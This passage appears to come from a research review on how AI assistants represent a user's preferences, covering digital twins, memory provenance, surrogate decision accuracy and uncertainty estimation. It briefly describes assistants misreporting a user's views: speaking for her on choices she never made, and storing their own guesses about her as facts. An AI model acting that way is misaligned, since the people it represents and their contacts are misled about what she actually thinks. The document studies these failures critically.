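| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 45.4% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.6% | 40.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites. With only twelve models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true relationship could be close to zero. The correlation also weakens to about −0.1 if Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-v4-flash are left out. The safer conclusion is that a low self-reported rate is no evidence that a model guesses less than other models.

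Self-audits are more useful for comparing responses by the same model. The researchers measured how well each model's audit separated its worse responses from its better ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus. Maya's assistant could therefore use an audit to decide which of its drafts to review again, though with some models the audit would help very little.

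The models did far better when the request was about evidence from the start. They were asked to list what they could infer from the three statements, mark each item as stated or inferred, and explain why. The judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the items incorrect. Listing inferences is easier than writing a letter, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that an assistant should collect its evidence before it drafts, when it has no finished sentence to defend.

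### Questions the record leaves open

Maya's record doesn't answer every question about her. Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic adds *unknown* to the usual values of true and false. When this logic is applied to a record, a statement is true if the record entails it, false if the record rules it out, and unknown if the record does neither. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) calls a question *determined* in the first two cases and *undetermined* in the third.

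"Unknown" means that the record doesn't show whether the statement is true, not that the person is undecided. If Maya wrote this morning that she hasn't decided, the record shows that "Maya supports the delay" is false rather than unknown.

Working out an answer from a person's record may take several steps. If Maya has written that she prefers February to March and March to April, her record determines that she prefers February to April, even though she never compared them. If she has written only that she prefers both February and March to April, her record doesn't determine her choice between February and March.

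A gap in the record doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Suppose a colleague asks whether Maya supports the delay and can also be in the office throughout March. The record doesn't show whether she supports the delay, but her holiday means she can't be there all month, so the answer to the combined question is no. If she could, the answer would be unknown.

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether language models recognise undetermined questions, meaning those that can't be answered from the information given. Each model received someone's ranked preferences and answered questions about them. A response to an undetermined question was correct only if it indicated that nobody could tell. The four models tested, which newer ones have since overtaken, were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

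The clearest failures came from comparing packages. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, tacos and soup. The ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer pizza and soup or sushi and tacos, because neither package is at least as good item by item. The models almost always chose the package with the top-ranked item, even when that package contained nothing else and the other contained twenty items. Accuracy was 100 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and type of ranking when one package was clearly better, but it never exceeded 20 per cent when neither was.

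The models also rarely mentioned the rule they had applied. When the researchers gave credit to responses that stated this rule as an assumption, no model's score rose by more than 17 percentage points. In a further test with GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, describing the ranking as a person's choice of meal made almost no difference.

Maya's record may show that she wants to launch her product without known bugs and also wants to be at the trade fair in February, but not which she would give up if she couldn't have both. An assistant that picks the wish she expressed more strongly is making that choice for her, and her colleague will think she made it herself.

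One possible remedy is to let the model choose "there is not enough information to decide". Hosseini and colleagues tried this on preference chains like the February, March and April example, but with 100 items and 150 stated comparisons. The questions that could be answered from those comparisons needed a chain of nine. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Determined, open prompt | Determined, with the option | Undetermined, open prompt | Undetermined, with the option |
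|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini improved with the option and lost nothing. Claude went from never recognising an undetermined question to always doing so, but it lost two-thirds of the answers it had previously found. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B scored very well on undetermined questions even without the option, because they often gave up before finding the chain and concluded that there was none, as their low scores on determined questions show. They would have ranked first on a test made up only of undetermined questions. There were only about 30 questions of each type, but the differences for Claude are too large to be chance.

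Hosseini and colleagues also let the models write and run programs. This removed the errors that came from long lists, but the models got every undetermined comparison of packages wrong because they had written their assumption into the code. Telling them not to make assumptions didn't reliably fix the problem either.

### Preferences in the wrong context

An entry in the record can be accurate and up to date but irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to fall asleep to. The memory system retrieves the preference because it and the request both concern music, and the assistant may then recommend fast tracks.

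Feng and colleagues tested this on pairs of a preference and a request. When the right response was to ignore the preference, people recognised this 86 per cent of the time. The four models did so between 6 and 38 per cent of the time, although they were instructed to judge whether each memory applied. When there were three to eight irrelevant preferences, people dismissed all of them in 75 per cent of cases, and no model did so in more than 12 per cent. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current systems may do better.

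Their remedy treats the wording of the request as evidence. The model estimates what the user wants with a form of Bayes' rule:

P(intent | memory, request) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory).

The last term is how likely the intent is given what the assistant remembers, and for this user it is high for rhythmic music. The term before it is how likely someone with that intent is to phrase the request this way. Someone who wanted fast, rhythmic music would hardly ask for help falling asleep, so for that intent this term is small enough to outweigh the stored preference. Feng and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy in judging intent by about 35 per cent and resolved about 80 per cent of the bad cases they had collected from a commercial assistant.

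When an agent writes to other people, the recipient is part of the context too. Maya may like jokes in messages to her team but not in a letter to a regulator. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models withhold a stored preference when it doesn't suit the recipient and the task, and found that neither reasoning ability nor prompting was enough to ensure this. When models succeeded, their reasoning often listed the stored preferences, judged each one against the recipient and task, and excluded the unsuitable ones before writing. A developer could build these steps into an assistant.

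Sometimes the record contains nothing on the subject, and the assistant has to rely on other kinds of information. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,504 invented personas. From conversations about someone's work and hobbies, a model had to infer a personality trait and then choose the way of coping with distress that psychologists associate with that trait. On the 128 test cases, the methods' average accuracy ranged from 18 to 24 per cent. Models that saw no history scored 21 per cent, and those given the full history scored 18.

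Even a perfect score on this task would not give an agent a basis to speak for someone, because the correct answers come from averages across many people. Jiang and colleagues describe these averages as weak priors for cases where a user has expressed no relevant preference, and warn against letting them override what the user says. An agent that reasons "Maya is conscientious, and conscientious people like to plan, so she wants the delay" makes the same mistake as one that relies on the engineers' survey, except that it uses personality instead of profession.

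### Outdated entries and stored guesses

Entries also go out of date. Maya may have preferred morning meetings until she began taking her child to school. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents can keep track of their evidence, treats every memory as evidence that needs a source, a period of validity, and a note of any conflict with other entries. To recognise that Maya's preference may be out of date, the assistant would need the date of her remark and some sign that her mornings have changed.

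The way a system updates its memory affects how easily it can catch such changes. If it overwrites old entries, its memory looks current, but a misreading can erase a correct entry and all trace of the conflict. If it only adds entries, nothing disappears, but the assistant has to work out which one still applies. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Mem0 loses the source of a fact when it updates the fact, Memobase deletes its sources, and MemGPT keeps a raw log. This comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, so it may not be neutral.

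An assistant creates a more serious problem when it stores its own guesses. Suppose Maya's assistant infers that she puts quality ahead of deadlines and saves this as a fact about her. A month later it checks a new draft, finds the entry, and labels the same stereotype "grounded". The assistant may also misread her sent mail. If it once told a colleague under her name that Maya supports March, it may later find that message and take it for her own words.

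Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot on how such guesses build up. Each model started with three facts about a person and updated its memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 held an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth. Nine of the twelve models added attributes at a nearly constant rate. The five that added them fastest removed only 0.4 to 5 per cent of their entries per round, while GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-8B replaced most of theirs each round.

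The pilot used only two invented people, and its instructions told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the growth is partly due to the design. The lack of corrections is harder to attribute to the design, because the instructions allowed them. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a later contradiction. GPT-5.5, for instance, kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a person who later described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

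They recommend marking each entry as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. In Maya's case, "puts quality ahead of deadlines" would at best be marked as inferred, with a link to her remark about bugs. When the assistant used the entry again, it would follow the link and see that her remark was only about known bugs. If Maya withdrew the remark, the system could also find every entry that depended on it. A message in her outbox would need a mark showing whether she or the assistant had written it.

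Several recent designs separate facts from inferences in the memory itself. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a system that stores the user's exact words and the claims derived from them as different types of entry, and requires every claim to link to its origin. *Agent Zero Memory* likewise separates facts tied to a source from inferences that remain open to revision. This is more reliable than telling the model to be careful, because the software can block an inference from being saved as a fact, whatever the model writes.

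*Eywa* (2026), which presents another such system, points out that a source link shows where an entry came from, not whether it is true. Maya may have been joking when she wrote the remark, or writing on behalf of her team. Even with the right evidence, the model that composes the reply may overgeneralise or answer for the wrong person. Sun and colleagues tested no remedies, so their results don't show how much source labels would reduce over-inference. The labels do let the assistant and Maya trace a sentence back to the words it came from.

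## How accurate predictions about an individual are

Source labels show which of the statements made by Maya's assistant are based on her words. If she has said or written nothing about a question, the labels don't help and the assistant can only predict her answer. How far to trust that prediction depends on how often such predictions are right. Researchers have tested this by building digital twins of people and comparing the twins' answers with the people's own answers to the same questions.

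### What to compare an accuracy figure with

Suppose the assistant predicts Maya's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about work and gets 75 right. Tossing a coin would have got about 50 right. But if most people at her company think alike, an assistant that knew nothing about Maya and always gave the majority's answer might have got 74 right. In that case, using Maya's record would have added only one correct answer.

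Language models can predict fairly well what most people say, so it is useful to compare a model given Maya's full record with the same model given no personal data. It is also useful to test the model with only demographic facts, such as her age, education and political party. If predictions from the full record are no more accurate than predictions from those facts, the model is predicting what people like Maya would say.

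Even someone who understood Maya perfectly wouldn't get all 100 right. People who answer the same question twice often give different answers, because they misread it, had no firm view, or changed their minds. Researchers therefore ask participants again after a short interval and count how often their answers match. This retest rate is a good benchmark for a twin's accuracy, but a twin can exceed it. Someone who says "yes" four times out of five will agree with herself 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a twin that always says "yes" will match her 80 per cent of the time.

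### Twins built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used all of these comparisons. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances), a personality questionnaire and five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

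In the current version of the paper, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 one person's material at a time and told it to answer as that person. They withheld the answers it had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows how often each source matched the person's original answers to the 150 core survey questions.

| Source of the answer | Match |
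|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

When given a person's demographics, the model predicted their answers about one percentage point more accurately than if it had always guessed the most common answer. When given the interview, it was ten points more accurate, so here its predictions reflected something about the individual.

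Accuracy figures for this study depend on the version and the method of calculation. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, cite 85 per cent from an earlier version. This score is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency when retested. The best twins now score 92 per cent on this measure, but guessing the most common answer, which uses no information about the person, scores 75 per cent. A fairer summary is that the best twins covered about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the participants' retest consistency (13.5 of 20.2 points).

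Some of their success came from using information in the interview. The interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and the model could infer the answer from it for about four in ten more. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. These are the grounded and reasonable claims described in the previous section. For the other half of the questions, the model had to extrapolate.

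More interview material improved accuracy only slightly. When the researchers removed a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

The results were different for the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.27 on average when it had demographics and by 0.29 when it had interview and survey answers. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Two-hour interviews about people's lives therefore did not help the model predict what they did with money, which matters for agents that negotiate on someone's behalf.

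Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed.

### New questions and old answers

The interviews and the General Social Survey cover many of the same topics, including family, work, religion and politics. Peng and colleagues asked people about less familiar topics in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a particular news article. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences, and GPT-4.1 used each person's answers to respond as that person.

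Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. This measure gives a lot of credit for near misses, so even random answers score 0.629. The correlation in the table measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

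| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.014 higher than the model scored with no personal data. The difference in accuracy between using the full record and using demographics is too small to distinguish from chance.

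The correlation did improve, and Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. With demographics alone, the model predicts 3 for both and is off by one each time. With the full record, it predicts 3 and 5. These predictions correctly show which person feels less in control, but each is still off by one.

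The 500 answers did help the model to rank people, but only weakly, since a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between them. Ranking may be enough for a researcher who wants to know what kind of person shares misinformation, but an agent that speaks for someone has to get that person's own answer right. Maya's assistant might correctly infer that she is keener on a delay than most engineers and still tell her colleague "yes" when she would have said "not quite".

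The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave with no personal data than to those of the people they represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from the model's answers by 0.175, from the people's by 0.252, and from those of twins given only demographic data by 0.132. The twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education, or political views far from the centre, so these people have more reason to distrust a twin that speaks for them.

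Park and colleagues repeated one of these checks and got the opposite result. Their best twins matched the person's answers on 73 per cent of questions, and matched the answers of a model given no information about the person on 64 per cent. Twins given only demographic information matched the person on 61 per cent and the model on 75 per cent.

The better model may explain part of the contrast, though Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no set-up they tried raised the correlation above 0.232. A more likely explanation is how closely the questions relate to what the record covers. Someone's account of her church and her family helps predict her answers to survey questions on religion much more than her view of a hiring algorithm. The interviews also didn't help Park's twins in the economic games, which is consistent with this explanation. No one has tested it directly,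 and the two studies differ in their questions, models and measures all at once.

### Answering for the profile

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) studied how models arrive at such answers. They described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, using 31 attributes: country, nine circumstances such as age and health, and 21 ratings of personal values. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change as each person.

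For every profile, the researchers also estimated the typical answer of real people who fit it.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the matched person | 0.28 | 0.26 | |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Variation due to the profile, as a share of all human variation | 62% | 47% | 19% |

Real people's answers depend only loosely on their profiles. About four-fifths of the variation between them comes from things the 31 attributes miss, such as personal history, mood and misreading the question. The models' answers depend on the profile far more, which Suchecki and Florès call *over-determination*. The models didn't even make the best use of the profile. A forecaster who always gave the typical answer would have reached a correlation of 0.44 with the real people, well above the models' 0.28 and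 0.26. (The estimate of the typical answer had the advantage of learning from other people's responses to the same questions.)

The models relied most on whichever attribute sounded most like the question. On the question of how responsible people feel for reducing climate change, a person's rating of "caring for nature" accounted for 62 per cent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 25 per cent in people's. For people, the country they lived in mattered more. Similarly, Maya's remark about known bugs sounds like an opinion about launch dates, so a model is likely to give it far more weight than it would have in Maya's own decision.

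The models' answers also varied less than people's own answers. One person in five said they were "not at all interested" in politics, but the models gave that answer only about once in a thousand times. If assistants like these answered a poll for their users, the results would show almost no one with that answer.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't recover the individual differences that its predictions miss. When GPT-5-mini answered the same questions three times for each of 1,000 people, the variation between runs was only 12 per cent of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained. A model can therefore give the same answer about a person every time and still be wrong.

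The profiles in this experiment contained no opinions on the questions' topics, so a richer record would probably produce more accurate predictions, as it did for Park and colleagues. The models were also prompted to play "a consumer", which is an odd framing for questions about religion and trust.

### The swap test

An accuracy score can't show where a right answer came from. The swap test can help, by replacing the principal's record with somebody else's and checking whether the answer changes. A tester who knows the true answers can also measure how much accuracy falls. Replacing Maya's record with a retired farmer's may change the answer only because the age and job are different, so a record from another engineer of her age is a better test of whether the model uses anything particular to her.

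Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) included swaps of this kind in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, a study of an existing service in which the AI twins of two strangers talk first so that a platform can decide whether to introduce their owners. The researchers used recorded video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. They set aside 355 calls between 710 different people. Each person's twin was a language model with a "persona card" listing the person's age, sex, education and personality scores, along with three excerpts from their other calls. The twins of each pair then had their own first conversation and rated each other.

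The table shows how well different sources predicted the real pair's average liking. The figures are rank correlations, so 1 means the pairs were ordered perfectly and 0 means there was no relationship.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
| The twins' conversation | 0.277 |
| Another pair's twin conversation | −0.038 |
| Persona card without any conversation | 0.218 |
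| The real conversation | 0.321 |
| Another pair's real conversation | 0.090 |
| Questionnaires, without a language model | 0.242 |
| Questionnaires and each person's past ratings, without a language model | 0.330 |

The simulated conversations predicted liking almost as well as the real ones. The correlation disappeared when the researchers swapped in another pair's conversation, so the prediction depended on how these two twins got on. When they instead swapped the persona card of the model that did the rating, most of the correlation remained, so the rating depended on what happened in the conversation and only slightly on the rater's persona.

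The AI twins' ratings were an unreliable guide to how much their owners liked each other. When two people rated each other differently, their twins identified which one had liked the other more in only 53 to 54 per cent of cases, barely better than chance. The twins also gave lower ratings, averaging 4.3 to 4.5 where the real people averaged 6.0.

The researchers then told each twin its owner's average past rating. This raised the twins' average rating to 5.7, and the correlation between a twin's rating and its owner's reached 0.284. When they gave each twin another person's average instead, the correlation fell to 0.005. This is an excellent result on the swap test, because it shows that the twins used information about their owners. However, they used little else, since they picked the keener partner in 57.8 per cent of cases, while choosing by past ratings alone did so in 56.1 per cent.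 A swap test can therefore detect an agent that ignores a person's record, but it can't show that an agent weighs the record as the person would.

#### Why a matching voice didn't help

Ye and colleagues tried two ways to make a twin talk more like its owner, which might also make it judge more like its owner. They trained a small add-on to the model, shared by all the twins, on the participants' speech. They also computed an adjustment to the model's internal activity for each person, meant to push it towards that person's style.

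In a first, planned round, combining the add-on with the personal adjustment brought no improvement. In a second, exploratory round with longer conversations, both methods made the predictions clearly worse. The correlation was 0.277 for the plain twins, 0.129 with the add-on, 0.004 with the personal adjustment and 0.094 with both. The transcripts suggest that the methods damaged the conversations, which contained the useful information. With the add-on, a speaker repeated a whole sentence in about 70 per cent of conversations, compared with 6 per cent for the plain twins and none for real people. The personal adjustment lengthened the typical turn to 18 words, compared with four for real speakers.

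This doesn't prove that a perfect imitation would fail too, because the personal adjustments were poor imitations that predicted people's speech no better than no adjustment at all. But even a good imitation of style would probably help little. How someone talks carries limited information about how they weigh up a new acquaintance, and nothing in the training on speech corrected the twin when it misjudged whom its owner would like.

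Training on judgments looked more promising. Ye and colleagues fitted a small statistical model to other real calls, combining the twin's impressions after the call with its owner's questionnaire and past ratings. Adding the twin's impressions raised the correlation with the owner's own rating from 0.204 to 0.260, though the confidence interval for that gain just reaches zero. For Maya's colleague, a reply in her phrasing is no better evidence of her opinion than one in flat prose, though it is more likely to convince him.

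### How well relatives do

People also find it hard to predict what someone would choose, even someone they have known for decades. The best evidence comes from medicine, where relatives often have to make a substituted judgment for a patient who can no longer decide. Researchers can't ask these patients whether the relative was right, so they give hypothetical scenarios to healthy people, or to patients who can still decide, and ask a relative of each to predict the answers.

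In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed research on how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review covered 16 studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates misrepresent the patient's wishes in about a third of cases, according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026). *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* is a later review than Shalowitz's and covers scenarios with dementia and other cognitive impairment. It found median agreement of 71 per cent, with results from 33 to 100 per cent.

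These percentages should be compared with the same baselines as the twins' scores. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered treatment for a stroke. In one scenario, a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Across the four scenarios, surrogates and patients agreed 76.5 per cent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

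A study of 50 pairs in the dementia review found that relatives did better after talking with the patient about such decisions, but the wider evidence is less encouraging. According to *I Wish I Knew*, earlier conversations may not make surrogates much more accurate, though they do make them less likely to say that they don't know. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates drew confidence from earlier discussions with their partner, and some of their errors may have come from their own attitude to risk. For example, a wife who would take a risky operation herself tends to think that her husband would too. The twins in Peng's studies make a similar error when their answers drift towards the model's default.

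The accuracy scores of digital twins and spouses cannot be compared directly, because random guessing does better on one task than the other. Park's twins scored 72.8 per cent on questions where a random guess gets 35 per cent, while a random guess at whether someone wants a treatment gets 50 per cent.

### Software that predicts patients' wishes

Because relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want, and many find the responsibility painful, some ethicists have suggested a statistical alternative. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces it mainly to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about what they would want in various medical situations, and record facts such as their age, education and religion. A model would then estimate what a patient would most likely choose,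 based on the answers of people with similar characteristics.

Predicting a patient's treatment preferences from demographics is like relying on the engineers' survey in Maya's case, and critics object to it for much the same reason. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* summarises the objection that treatment decisions should follow from the patient's own values, which correlations with race, age or income don't supply.

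In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a version that would learn from the individual. Developers would train a language model on the patient's own data, possibly including social-media posts, to create a kind of psychological twin. Critics have also objected to this version on philosophical, practical and ethical grounds. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, supporters of the predictor accept that some of these concerns have weight, but deny that they are reasons not to develop it.

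Much of that debate assumes that personal data would make the predictions specific to the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The study had four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, read people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. Access to the posts didn't consistently make the models more accurate, and longer extracts didn't reliably help. Errors were largest for people with unusually high or low scores, because the models often stayed near the middle of the scale. A personal predictor would be most useful for these people, since a population average is already fairly accurate for the rest. Newer models may read posts better, but most people post little about treatments such as ventilators.

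*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a sick relative. Of these, 21 supported using a tool to predict a patient's preferences, but they wanted surrogates to decide how to use the prediction. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

#### The ACPAgent workshops

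Sim and colleagues let fifteen adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, try ACPAgent, an agent that is close to a personal predictor. Participants set it up by telling it what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each one, they decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons, then said whether they agreed.

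Just after reading the agent's recommendation, participants agreed with it in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. In nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had chosen a few minutes earlier, so it had predicted the participant's own decision in 56 of the 75 cases, or 75 per cent.

In the published table of decisions, 12 of the 15 participants wanted resuscitation in the first scenario and 12 refused it in the last. A rule that gave everyone the most common answer for each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 decisions, three fewer than the agent. That rule depends on already knowing the participants' answers, and with so few people neither number is precise. Still, most of the agent's success could have come from knowing how people in general feel about resuscitation at different stages of an illness.

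The nine changes of mind are harder to interpret. The agent may have drawn the right conclusion from values that the participants had stated but not applied, or its reasoning may simply have persuaded them. Asking the same questions again two weeks later, without showing the recommendations, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

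## Estimating the agent's uncertainty about a person

An overall accuracy of 75 per cent doesn't show which of a digital twin's answers are wrong. Maya's assistant needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong about the particular question it has received. It also needs to assess whether more information would help, because its answers to two questions can be equally uncertain for different reasons.

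### Uncertainty that more evidence would remove

A colleague asks the assistant whether Maya supports the March launch, and whether she will want soup or salad at Thursday's team lunch. The assistant rates both at fifty-fifty. It is uncertain about the launch because the record has gaps. Maya decides on lunch at the counter and takes soup about half the time, so more records of her past lunches wouldn't improve that forecast.

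Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty from chance *aleatoric*, after the Latin for dice. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no extra data would take a prediction past 50 per cent. But as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, point out, someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could do better. They therefore count uncertainty as epistemic if obtainable information would remove it, and measure it as a drop in entropy:

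reducible uncertainty = H(answer | record) − average H(answer | record, new fact).

*H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The average is over everything the new fact might turn out to be.

In the launch example, it would help the assistant to know whether the product has known bugs. Suppose it is equally likely to have them or not, and the assistant would put the probability that Maya supports a delay at 90 per cent if there are bugs and 10 per cent if there are none. Either answer would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits. Asking Maya would remove nearly all of the original 1 bit. In the lunch example, no fact in her history would reduce the entropy, because the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

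Only reducible uncertainty is a reason to ask Maya for her view. If she would say "yes" on Monday and "no" on Thursday, asking on Monday makes a changeable answer look like a settled opinion. The retests of Park's participants showed that some variation of this kind is normal. The assistant can still ask Maya to pick soup or salad, since someone has to order the food, but that is a request for a decision, and her reply won't improve the next forecast.

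Researchers don't use the two labels consistently. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) calls the ambiguity of a question aleatoric, and *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) does the same for a user's unstated preferences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to the earlier usage because aleatoric uncertainty is by definition irreducible, yet asking the user is meant to reduce it. A developer who borrows a method should therefore check which kind of uncertainty it measures.

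### Five ways to estimate uncertainty

| Method | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The question, the record and a request for a number | The model writes its confidence as part of its reply | A percentage |
| Token probabilities | A question with fixed answers, and access to the model's internal probabilities | Divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" | A number from 0 to 1 |
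| Agreement across samples | The same prompt, run many times with some randomness | Group the answers by meaning and count them | The share of the commonest answer, or the entropy |
| Disagreement across completions | The record, plus several plausible versions of what it leaves out | Answer once for each version and compare | The uncertainty due to the missing facts |
| Internal probe | The model's activations, and past questions with known answers | Train a small classifier to recognise wrong answers | A score that still needs calibration |

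Any model can be asked to state its confidence, but the number it gives is usually too high. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that these numbers tend to fall between 80 and 100 per cent. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the answer was right.

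A model's stated confidence also depends on the role it is playing, which matters for an assistant that writes as Maya. Giving a model a demographic role can raise or lower its stated confidence without changing its accuracy. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), models judging the relevance of documents were less overconfident when they played someone careless or anxious. Low stated confidence might therefore reflect the personality the model imagines for Maya rather than how much the record contains.

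Models are also more overconfident about their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that calibration was better in every case when the same answers were placed in the user's message. The assistant could therefore submit its draft for rating as if someone else had written it. The experiment used general-knowledge questions, so this approach is untested for opinions.

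Token probabilities give an estimate of a model's uncertainty without requiring it to write a number. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. In general, these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. However, the probability of "yes" measures how likely the model is to write that word, which may be high because people usually answer such questions with "yes". Token probabilities are also hard to interpret in free text, where the probability of one answer is split among wordings such as "yes", "sure" and "she's in favour". Many commercial services don't reveal them.

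#### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose the assistant asks the model twenty times whether Maya supports the delay and gets "yes" every time. The wording varies between runs, but the record and the model's training stay the same. If the model has a strong bias towards the view that engineers like to take their time, all twenty answers will reflect it, and the model might also answer "yes" twenty times when given an empty record. A swap test would help show whether the agreement has anything to do with Maya.

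*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gives evidence that making simulated people more consistent can make them less individual. When the researchers made ordinary simulated voters as consistent as real people, the voters in each party converged on that party's most common pattern of answers. All the simulated voters became less consistent when the questions were reworded, so repeating a single wording overstates how stable an answer is. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that a simulated person's consistency depends partly on stereotypes about the assigned role and on the model's default persona.

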